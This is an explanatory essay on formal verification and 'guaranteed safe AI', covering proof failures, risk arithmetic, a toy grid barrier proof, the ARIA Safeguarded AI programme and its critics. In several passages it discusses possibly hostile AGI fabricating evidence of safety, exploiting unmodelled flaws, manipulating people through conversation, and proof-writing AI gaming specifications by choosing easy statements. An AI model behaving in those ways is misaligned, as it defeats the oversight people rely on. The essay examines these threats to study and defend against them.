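Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating. Jon Bentley gave a proof that it was correct in his well-known 1986 book *Programming Pearls*. Twenty years later, Joshua Bloch of Google reported that nearly all versions were broken, including one he had written for the programming language Java, whose bug had gone unnoticed for about nine years.

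The error occurs when the program finds the middle by adding the positions of the two ends, *low* and *high*, and dividing by 2. A typical whole number in Java can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. If *low* is 1.2 billion and *high* is 1.6 billion, the middle should be 1.4 billion, but the computer gets about −0.75 billion and the program fails. Writing *low* + (*high* − *low*)/2 avoids the problem. Bentley's reasoning was correct for mathematical integers, but he wrongly assumed that a computer's integers behave the same way. Only lists of more than about a billion entries expose the difference. Few computers in 1986 could have held one, so the simplification was harmless until computers became faster and had more memory.

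CompCert had a similar gap. On PowerPC processors, one instruction has room for a number between −32,768 and 32,767, but CompCert's model of the processor set no such limit. Yang and colleagues found that the compiler sometimes produced an instruction containing −44,432. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected it, so no wrong code got through.

The same thing can happen to a model that many people share. The xv6 project found a bug in the Sail description of RISC-V, which experts maintain as a reference. The SP1 theorems use that description to define correct behavior. Proofs that rely on the same model aren't independent evidence, because a mistake in the model can affect them all.

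### Faults in the connecting code

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Such systems keep data consistent across several computers even when some crash or messages get lost. The study found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong answers. None was in the protocols central to the proofs, where unverified distributed systems often have bugs.

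Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. When a server in Verdi restarted, for example, it tried to open the file containing its saved data. If the operating system temporarily couldn't open the file, the connecting code continued as if there were no saved data, even though the proof assumed that a server recovers what it saved. Three bugs were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. In IronFleet, the tools could report that code had passed verification even though the program that searches for proofs had crashed.

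Fonseca and colleagues then wrote tests aimed at the boundary between proved and unproved code that automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. This is encouraging because it suggests that testers can concentrate on a small part of a verified system. Standard tests also caught the SP1 bug. But despite heavy use, the WPA2 flaw lasted twelve years after the proof and Bentley's overflow lasted twenty. Tests would have exposed these flaws only if somebody had thought to block a particular message in the first case or build an enormous list in the second.

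### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of proofs about software long before most such proofs existed. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis observed that mathematicians come to trust a theorem only as colleagues read its proof, teach it, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. De Millo and his coauthors thought this would never happen with proofs about programs, because such proofs are long and boring and would therefore add little confidence.

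Proof checkers have answered much of this objection. When a commenter under Schneier's post asked who was going to read six million lines of Lean, the answer was that nobody had to. The objection still applies to whatever the checker accepts without proof, such as the 26,000 trusted lines in the Signal project. Keles notes that seL4 and CompCert went through something like the social process. Other researchers reviewed and built on them, their developers had reputations to lose, and they still had bugs. Keles's rough guess is that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, but the number of people able to judge a specification has not grown that fast.

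AI can write the specifications too, but so far much less reliably than the proofs. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, a researcher deliberately gives an AI system the false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The system translated the step into Lean but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false answer. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's basic checks, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. A system rewarded for finished proofs also has an incentive to choose statements that are easy to prove.

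A second line of criticism concerned the physical world. Smith had argued in 1985 that a proof only connects one description with another. James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). Logic can settle questions about algorithms, which are abstract objects, but a running program is a physical process, and Fetzer argued that claims about physical processes always depend on observation. Ten computer scientists protested in a joint letter that Fetzer had misrepresented what people in verification were trying to do.

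Fetzer was right about the principle, and Bentley's binary search is a neat example of a correct algorithm implemented in a faulty program. But we can't tell from the principle how much uncertainty is left. With proofs about compiled code, the remaining uncertainty can be small, because it is mostly about the behaviour of processors and operating systems, which engineers can test very thoroughly. It is much harder to know whether the uncertainty can be made as small for a system whose surroundings include people and markets, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't by itself settle that.

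The dispute reached AI safety in 2013, when Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, published *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. ("Friendliness" was MIRI's word for an AI having goals that are good for people.) Muehlhauser wanted to correct the impression that MIRI expected certainty from proofs. One example in the post is an encryption scheme Michael Rabin published in 1979. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone who can reverse this can also find the primes, and finding them is extremely hard if *n* is large.

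The proof is correct, but its method also shows an attacker who can get numbers decrypted on request how to find the secret primes. Suppose *n* is 77. The attacker squares 10, which leaves a remainder of 23, and asks for the decryption of 23. The reply may be 32, because 32 squared also leaves 23. The difference between 32 and 10 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77, so the secret primes are 7 and 11. The scheme is safe against someone who can only read encrypted messages, but attackers have every reason to look for something the proof assumes they can't do.

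### Putting a number on false premises

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to include such doubts in an estimate of risk. Their paper *Probing the Improbable* (2010) was about arguments that some disaster is extremely unlikely, such as the assurances that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth. A tiny probability that comes out of an argument holds only if the argument is sound. The full probability of failure is

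P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | unsound) × P(unsound).

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose somebody proves that a system has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a year, but there is a 1% chance that a premise is false. Suppose also that with a false premise the system would have a 1% chance of failing. The total is then at most

0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01,

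or about 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the proved figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Improving the proved bound to one in a trillion would change almost nothing, whereas reducing the doubt about the premises from 1% to 0.1% would make the total ten times smaller.

The proof may still be worth having. If the system would have had a 1% chance of failing without this work, the risk has fallen by a factor of 100. But the figure of one in a billion deserves little belief. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in an argument's theory, in its model and in its calculations. A proof checker removes nearly all the mistakes in calculation, but most failures of verified software have come from mistakes in the theory or the model.

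A 1% chance of a false premise may also be too optimistic for a large system. Fonseca and colleagues examined three large verified systems and found false premises in all of them. A single gate with a few lines of code and one clear requirement should do much better, although binary search is also short and clearly specified, and proofs about it still relied on a false premise.

The second term also grows with time. If a false premise creates a 1% risk of failure each year, it creates a 63% risk over a century. Since the probability that a premise was false from the start is 1%, the total risk over a century is about 0.6%. The one-in-a-billion bound allows a risk of only one in ten million over the same period. The total keeps rising towards 1%, and it can go higher if premises that are true today become false.

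## What would a proof about an AI acting in the world contain?

Verified compilers and messaging code have fairly simple surroundings, mainly a processor, an operating system and a network. An AI that runs a power grid also affects people and machinery, so a proof of its safety needs a model of them too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals with three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

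They compare the idea to bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later helped engineers bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They argue that above some level of danger, AI developers should have to show that a system is safe, and that experimental tests alone can't show this.

### The guarantee

Let π be the AI's policy, the rule that picks its next action from everything it has observed and done so far. Let *M* be the set of worlds that the model allows, and *p* the largest acceptable risk. The guarantee then has the form

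P(violation | π, *m*) ≤ *p* for every world *m* in *M*.

The guarantee has to hold for infinitely many conditions, including the worst ones. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, contrasts such a guarantee with ordinary evaluations, which estimate how often a system gives unsafe answers to a finite list of questions.

The formula handles two kinds of uncertainty. Given a state of the world and an action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The probabilities can express known risks, such as an engineer's rough estimate of how often a machine breaks down. When nobody can give sensible odds, which is known as Knightian uncertainty, the model includes every possibility, and the guarantee has to hold for each. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, because a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable may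 be impossible to build. The world model would list a range of things people might do, without predicting which.

The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, to include too much rather than too little. A model that allows everything the real system could do, and perhaps more, is called a sound over-approximation, and anything that is safe in such a model is also safe in reality.

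Without a world model, a proof can only be about the AI's inputs and outputs. For example, the theorem about the spending gate covers only the total that the gate records. A theorem about the money that leaves the family's account would need a model of the payment company.

### A small power grid

Dalrymple lists balancing electricity grids as a possible early use of these methods. A real grid is far too complicated to verify by hand, but an invented one shows how the parts of a proof fit together.

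An island has a battery and one generator with a maximum output of 100 megawatts (MW). An AI turns the generator up or down, by at most 20 MW per hour. If demand exceeds the generator's output, the battery supplies the difference. Surplus power charges the battery until it is full, and the rest goes to waste. The AI may run the generator low to save fuel when it expects low demand in the evening.

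- **World model.** The state consists of the generator's output *g* and the energy in the battery *e*, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). Demand *d* can be anything from 0 to 100 MW and can jump at any moment.
- **Specification.** The grid must never need energy that the battery doesn't have. The forbidden region is therefore *e* < 0, which in practice would mean a blackout.
- **Verifier.** It has to show that the state never enters the forbidden region, whatever demand does.

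The spending limit could serve as its own invariant, but "the battery isn't overdrawn" can't. Suppose the generator is running at 60 MW, the battery holds 10 MWh and demand jumps to 100 MW. Even if the AI turns the generator up as fast as possible, the battery runs out after 16 minutes. The AI therefore has to act well before the battery is empty, and the proof has to specify how early.

Let *s* = 100 − *g*, the worst shortfall that demand could cause at the current output. Closing this gap at full speed takes *s*/20 hours, and the average shortfall during that time is *s*/2. The battery may therefore have to supply *s*/20 × *s*/2 = *s*²/40 MWh. At an output of 60 MW, this comes to 40 MWh. Now define

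*B* = *s*²/40 − *e*,

which is the reserve the grid might need minus the reserve it has. *B* is an example of a barrier function, a number calculated from the state that separates the forbidden region from every state the system can reach. It proves safety if it meets three conditions.

1. ***B* is at most 0 at the start.** If the generator starts at 60 MW and the battery at 60 MWh, *B* = 40 − 60 = −20.
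2. ***B* is above 0 throughout the forbidden region.** There *e* is negative, so −*e* is positive, and *s*²/40 is never negative.
3. **Whenever *B* is 0 or more, it can't rise.** This has to be true for every possible demand.

The third condition depends on what the AI does. Suppose that whenever *B* is 0 or more, the AI raises the generator's output as fast as possible, or keeps it at 100 MW if it is already there. While the output is rising, *s* falls by 20 MW per hour. The derivative of *s*²/40 with respect to *s* is *s*/20, so the required reserve falls by 20 × *s*/20 = *s* MWh per hour. The battery loses *d* − *g* per hour, which is at most 100 − *g*, or *s*. The required reserve therefore falls at least as fast as the battery's charge, and *B* can't rise. At 100 MW the battery can't lose energy, so *B* can't rise there either.

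To get above 0, *B* would have to rise while it was already 0 or more, which is impossible. The grid therefore never enters the forbidden region, however long it runs.

This proof doesn't depend on the AI's forecasts, and the AI can take any action while *B* is below 0. The proof also covers hostile behaviour within the model. Someone who hacked thousands of car chargers and switched them on at the worst moment could not cause a blackout if total demand stayed within 100 MW. If demand could reach 110 MW, *B* could rise by 10 MWh per hour even with the generator speeding up, and the proof would fail. The engineers can't solve this by allowing for much higher demand, because no schedule for a 100 MW generator could be safe if demand might stay at 150 MW.

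A verifier only has to check that the AI follows one rule, without understanding how the AI plans its schedules. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this may often be easier than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. The verifier could check each order before it reaches the generator, or prove in advance that the AI will always follow the rule, though that proof is harder if the AI is a neural network.

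So far the risk is zero. Now suppose that the generator may break down, with a chance of at most one in a million in any hour, whatever has happened before. The barrier argument still works until the first breakdown, so the chance of a blackout in a year of 8,760 hours is below 0.9%, and the AI meets a specification that allows 1% a year. Over a century, though, the chance of a breakdown could reach about 58%. A guarantee without an end date needs something stronger, such as the danger score, or supermartingale, described earlier.

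### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts on its own scale, by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Level 4 in one column of this table therefore isn't comparable with level 4 in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
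| 1 | A black-box simulator, trained on data | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models of their own | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
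| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks defining some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in all possible worlds | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | Automated search that also uses the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
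| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, plus a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The island grid does well on this scale. Its proof takes a few paragraphs, which is level 10, and its world model and specification would be at level 3 once experts had audited the model. But a high level in one column can't make up for a low one in another, because a level 10 proof based on a level 1 simulator would be about a simulated world that nobody understands.

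Level 4 world models would draw on physical laws that physicists know extremely well, but Dalrymple and colleagues admit that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough for a safety proof. Whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. The researchers expect real systems to mix levels, with rigorous models of sensors and machinery and weaker ones of social life.

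Specifications also become harder to write as the AI's task becomes more general. The eight examples in their paper range from translating computer code between languages, where the new program has to do the same as the old one, to stabilising the climate, where the specification includes the health of the ecosystem. Dalrymple's thesis offers a general template. It requires that

P(someone suffers harm who would not have if the AI had done nothing) < 0.0001.

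The world model has to predict what would happen both with the AI and without it, and somebody has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. They say that applying this definition to a complex world is "to put it mildly, a challenge". Doing nothing can also be a poor default. An island grid would soon fail if nobody controlled it, so an AI could cause a blackout and still pass a test that compares it with doing nothing.

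It must be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely, unlike the open-ended goals that developers often give AI systems, such as getting as much reward as possible. Once the AI has met the specification, it gains nothing by trying to do better, which relieves what Dalrymple and colleagues call optimisation pressure. On the island, a schedule that keeps a full reserve is enough, and one with a larger reserve doesn't count as safer.

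### Is proof the only path?

Dalrymple and colleagues call for a mixture of methods and accept that there may be other routes to a quantitative guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that provable safety is the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research.

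Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGI to surpass the best people at hacking, persuasion and planning, and they expect some AGIs to be malicious or have malicious users. They argue that such an adversary would search for any weakness to exploit, and could fabricate evidence that a system was safe or talk people into believing it. But even the most capable AI can't prove a false theorem, provided that the logic and the checker are sound. People can therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust. They need to understand only the specification and the checker, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath proof system that takes 300 lines of Python.

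They imagine a world where the only AGI anyone uses consists of proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof of its own compliance. AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and people or other AI systems would translate these into ordinary programs, which are easier to verify. Special hardware would not run anything without a valid proof. In their example, a terrorist group wants to use AI to make a virus. The AI would not design it, DNA synthesis machines would not make it and drones would not spread it, because each step would need a proof of safety.

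To argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough, they cite Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that follows from a set of axioms can be proved from them. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof. A capable enough AGI may then find that way.

The first step is right for a fully described finite machine. If no reachable state is unsafe, a list of all the reachable states is a proof. But the list may be too long to write out. A device with 300 bits of memory can have about 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shorter proofs often exist, as the barrier function shows, but nobody can count on finding one. So a system may be safe even if we have no proof of it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that this is possible in theory, and reply that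 people would then have to make decisions without a guarantee.

That reply supports a narrower conclusion than their title suggests. If "guarantee" means proof, then only proof can provide one, nearly by definition. The claim that humanity probably can't survive without proof also depends on adversaries finding nearly every flaw and being able to do irreparable damage with it. That is plausible for flaws in a bank's software on the open internet, but much less plausible for flaws that attackers can't reach or whose effects people can notice and repair.

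As with Rabin's encryption scheme, a proof also covers only the attacks that its model of the adversary includes. In the grid example, an attacker could leave demand alone and falsify the battery's meter, so that the AI calculates the wrong value of *B*. Tegmark and Omohundro ask for formal models of such physical attacks. They also propose using several sensors whose readings can be compared, and hardware that erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it. Each defence needs its own model and specification.

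They suggest starting with properties that are easy to specify, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Even a proof of this may not make the computer secure. They mention that for 15 years the code for preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the lock opened only for the correct code could have been valid that whole time.

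Their best point is that people can use proofs from an AI they don't trust. The AI-written proofs about Signal and the open-source libraries already work this way. This point holds even if proof isn't the only path to safety.

### Britain's attempt to build it

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest attempt described here to make these ideas practical, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, the first programme director, published the original thesis in February 2024.

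The thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only after a proof checker has accepted a certificate of its safety. AI systems of roughly human ability would help experts write the world model and specification, and people would review every change. A possibly superhuman AI would learn to do the task in a form that is easy to verify, while another AI searched for the proof. The work was divided into three technical areas, covering the modelling language and checker, the machine learning, and applications. The goal was to show that an AI with a quantitative guarantee could outperform existing operations in at least one narrow domain.

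Dalrymple also had a political aim. If the method worked, countries and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such gatekeepers. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model, this agreement could be stable if reaching safety took less than 15 years and the restricted AI provided more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine learning. In November 2025 it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive without ARIA's money. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be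 chosen, and ARIA stopped the selection after a colleague asked why it didn't do so at once.

*Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the thesis, appeared in May 2026 under a new programme director, Nora Ammann. It moves the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. Its second reason for changing course is that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

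The tools are supposed to help large numbers of AI agents build and check formal models together. The work includes a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks, and a shared database that can require a proof before it accepts a new entry. As Ammann explains, when AI does more of the proving, trust in the results depends mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is also developing ways for people to inspect those. Social scientists are studying who should decide what risks are acceptable.

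The infrastructure is also meant to handle certificates like the barrier function. The one for the island grid took only a little algebra. For a neural network that controls a real grid, writing a certificate by hand may be impossible, but an AI can train a second neural network to serve as one. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, and when a check fails, the counterexample can guide the next attempt. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on certificates based on supermartingales and on formally certifying AI agents.

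Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent. It built systems with verified components, including the seL4 kernel, and Ammann reports that they withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. A verified firewall would help protect the island's generator from false orders, but it would not show that the AI's own orders keep the island supplied with electricity.

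ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each system. The funding is £2.5–3.5 million for each building team and £2–3 million for the attackers, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA has not yet announced the first-round winners, so this part of the programme has no results.

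Events since the change of course support Dalrymple's forecast about software. Within a year, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's AI systems were writing millions of lines of checked proofs. But these proofs are about programs whose surroundings engineers can describe precisely, as they also can in cybersecurity. The harder goal of 2024, a guarantee about an AI controlling something physical, remains a goal, and Ammann plans to move into energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. For climate, epidemics and whole economies, the programme more modestly wants models that people can inspect and combine, and it may check them for consistency rather than correctness.

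## Can a model cover what nobody has thought of?

A guarantee about the island grid protects the islanders only if the real island never does anything the world model rules out. Engineers can make a good case that a battery and a generator will stay within the model, but critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone could make that case for people, markets and living things. Andrew Dickson set out this criticism in 2024 as a series of challenges. Nora Ammann, who later became director of ARIA's programme, replied in 2025, and Steve Omohundro argued with Dickson directly.

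### Symbols and machines

Dickson's first challenge is that proofs concern symbols, whereas an AI may act in the physical world. Fetzer made much the same point about ordinary programs in 1988, but Dickson adds a useful example. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the chance of failure only from 50% to about 40%.

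Dickson also argues from the lack of examples. A proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a great deal of money, and companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars, yet nobody sells either with such a proof. This was reasonable evidence in 2024, but proofs were missing partly because of their cost. Hardly anyone sold ordinary software with proofs then, and two years later AI was writing such proofs in bulk. Omohundro had replied that both the need for proofs and the means of producing them might soon change quickly.

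In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library used by about a million developers, argues that a world model only moves the problem, because its builders then have to convince everyone that it matches the world well enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather the builders spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it would.

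Ammann replies that every plan for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets people inspect them. That is an advantage over assumptions hidden in training data, but it doesn't help with ones nobody noticed making, such as the spending gate model's assumption that there are no fees. A list of threats has the same weakness, so this is hardly a reason to prefer threat modelling.

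Even an accurate model may describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser, which makes DNA to order, could know that its circuits match those in the proof and contain no defects or back doors. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods for tying a proof to a particular system, but accepts that someone must still ensure the hardware hasn't been tampered with. Dickson thinks that would take continuous physical inspections.

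### Bounds instead of simulations

Dickson's next two challenges are that the worst threats are too complex to model, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions such a model needs. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one very simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. As for starting conditions, a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

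Ammann answers that a model has to be sound but not exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be completely reliable without predicting the temperature. This is the idea behind a sound over-approximation, and it also reduces the need for measurements. Suppose the island's battery meter may be wrong by up to 5 MWh. If the AI always assumes that the battery holds 5 MWh less than the meter shows, the barrier proof still works, but the island needs a slightly larger reserve.

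For viruses, Ammann proposes testing only whether a virus can get into a human cell. A computer would take each protein the virus codes for, pair it with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model how the two interact within a tiny patch of membrane. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anybody. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells, but those errors wouldn't let a dangerous virus through.

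This is a good reply to the claim that we would need to simulate a body, though Ammann admits that even the smaller calculation is currently too hard. That calculation would also answer a narrower question than whether the DNA is harmful. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells, so the sequence wouldn't need to get in by itself. A virus that attacks wheat could cause a famine without entering a human cell, and a virus that can't infect people today might mutate until it can.

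Tegmark and Omohundro's paper includes a more modest idea, a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are on a list, the machine only has to compare sequences, and the proof needs hardly any biology. But the list can't include a virus that an AI has yet to invent.

### How far down the physics goes

Dickson says that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules for a proof to use. Omohundro disagrees about physics. He argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models that connect to them.

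In the discussion that followed, people argued about whether those theories could predict when water freezes. Supercomputers can calculate the behaviour of only about two protons and neutrons from the basic theory, and the oxygen nucleus in water has 16. Physicists therefore switch to simpler theories for nuclei, then for molecules, then for liquids. One side held that physicists know what each switch leaves out and why it doesn't matter. The other replied that the approximations differ from one application to the next and rely on experiments at every level. Someone who knew only quantum theory, and had never seen water freeze, would have no idea what kinds of ice form under pressure.

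Both sides can be right about water, but a safety proof also needs an upper limit on the error of each simplification. Engineers usually work without such a limit, relying on testing and a safety margin instead. Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, so the developers represented it with three extra springs. The model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had proved a limit on how much its behavior could differ from that of real rubber.

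Omohundro adds that engineers can design new systems that are easy to verify, rather than having to verify existing ones. This is probably the best reply to Dickson where people build the whole system, though the builders still have to choose the right level of detail for their model. In an attack called Rowhammer, which Omohundro has discussed, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. In a purely digital model, reading one row can't change another, so the designers have to include the electrical effect in the model or build a chip that prevents it.

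### Probabilities for people who don't know

Many risks have no well-founded probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends ways of handling uncertainty about AI that don't require experts to settle on one number. Imprecise probability is the method that suits a world model. It represents ignorance with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

Suppose that a severe storm hits the island on 1 night in 100, according to long records. Engineers have just installed a new kind of transformer, which they believe can fail only in a storm. They can say only that its chance of failing in one is somewhere between 10% and 60%. If it fails, the island has a blackout. The chance of a blackout on any night is therefore between

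0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1% and 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.6%.

An engineer who had to pick one figure might choose 35%, the middle of the range, which makes the chance of a blackout 0.35%. The system would then meet a specification that allows up to 0.5%. But a guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set, and the worst one gives 0.6%, so the system fails when the full set is used.

Ignorance doesn't always prevent a proof. If the engineers knew nothing about how the transformer copes with storms, its chance of failing in one could be anything from 0 to 100%. The chance of a blackout would still be at most 1%, so the system would meet a specification that allowed 1%.

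All these figures depend on the assumption that the transformer fails only in storms. If it can also overheat on a hot, still evening, the true probability may be outside the range, even if the engineers made that range wide. The set accounts only for their uncertainty about a risk they have thought of.

### Too loose or too tight

Modellers could try to cover the unforeseen by adding an event called "something else", which can happen at any time and have any effect, including catastrophe. But a safety guarantee has to hold in every world the model allows. If catastrophe is certain in one of those worlds whatever the AI does, no AI can meet the guarantee, not even one that is switched off. Removing that world may make a proof possible, but the proof would then depend on the assumption that we don't live in it.

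So a model can be too loose to prove anything or too tight to be sound. Commenting on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds did not believe anyone could avoid both problems for the systems that matter, and also objected that monitoring an AI for departures from its model would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That second objection seems too harsh, because someone who is 99% sure of a model still has good reason to watch for signs that it is wrong.

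One possible solution is to count only the harm the AI causes. Dalrymple's template does this by comparing what happens with the AI to what happens if it does nothing, so an asteroid that would strike either way doesn't count against it. But a loose model also has to allow for unknown chains of cause and effect. In one of its worlds, turning up the generator at 6 p.m. sets off a disaster nobody can explain, and in another, waiting until 7 p.m. to turn it up does. Every policy therefore causes a disaster in some world, except doing nothing, which passes by definition.

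The modellers could instead put a limit on how likely "something else" is. If they say its chance is at most 0.1% a year and treat it as a catastrophe whenever it happens, they can add that risk to the one they have proved. This may be enough for a system that will run for a few years. But the 0.1% is a judgement, like the probability of a false premise that Ord and colleagues put into their formula. A yearly risk of 0.1% also adds up to about 10% over a century, so this approach can't support a guarantee with no end date.

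The dilemma is much less serious where something physical limits the effects of events nobody has imagined. Suppose the island has 10,000 homes, each limited by a fuse to 10 kW. Total demand can't exceed 100 MW, whatever people plug in. The modellers don't need to foresee new appliances, hacked car chargers or changes in people's habits, because all of these affect the grid only through the fuses. The model can leave the causes open and include only the limit on their combined effect. The spending gate works for merchants who don't exist yet for the same reason. Somebody still has to check that no wiring bypasses the fuses, but an electrician can investigate that.

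### Modelling people

Ammann says guaranteed safe AI suits areas that scientists understand well and where small disturbances don't grow out of control, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on what individuals do, unless their differences average out.

Averaging can give very tight limits. Suppose each of the 10,000 homes has a 2-kilowatt heater, and each heater is on with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The average load is 2 MW with a standard deviation of 0.06 MW, so the chance that it exceeds 2.3 MW at a given moment is below one in a million. If a rumour about a coming power cut then persuades everybody to heat their homes at once, the load is 20 MW. The fuses would still limit the load, but the statistical limit fails because people are no longer acting independently. The same would happen if an AI, or somebody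 using one, talked to all of them.

Nothing in a conversation limits its effects the way a fuse limits current. Ammann wrote that these methods were meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they can model and exploit human psychology. Another critic asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. If the model allows a person to do anything after reading any message, it allows someone to disable the safety equipment after reading "good morning", so no message counts as safe. If the model rules out sensible people doing such things in response to ordinary text, it leaves out manipulation, the danger in question. Dickson gives a similar example about misinformation. A chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech or an email to anyone in the world, so it isn't clear whose minds to model. Even a genuine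 photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

Ammann largely concedes the point about chatbots, saying that natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. For some other tasks, requiring the AI to prove that its answer is the only correct one avoids the need to model the reader. The AI can then only give that answer or decline. That choice conveys at most one bit of information, and the AI has no freedom to choose words that might manipulate anyone.

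This could work for a calculation with a single solution. But most plans, designs and pieces of advice have many acceptable versions, and the critic asked what share of economically valuable work would be left. Ammann mentions a weaker version that limits how much information the AI's choice among answers can carry. That would make manipulation harder, but nobody knows how much information it takes to manipulate someone.

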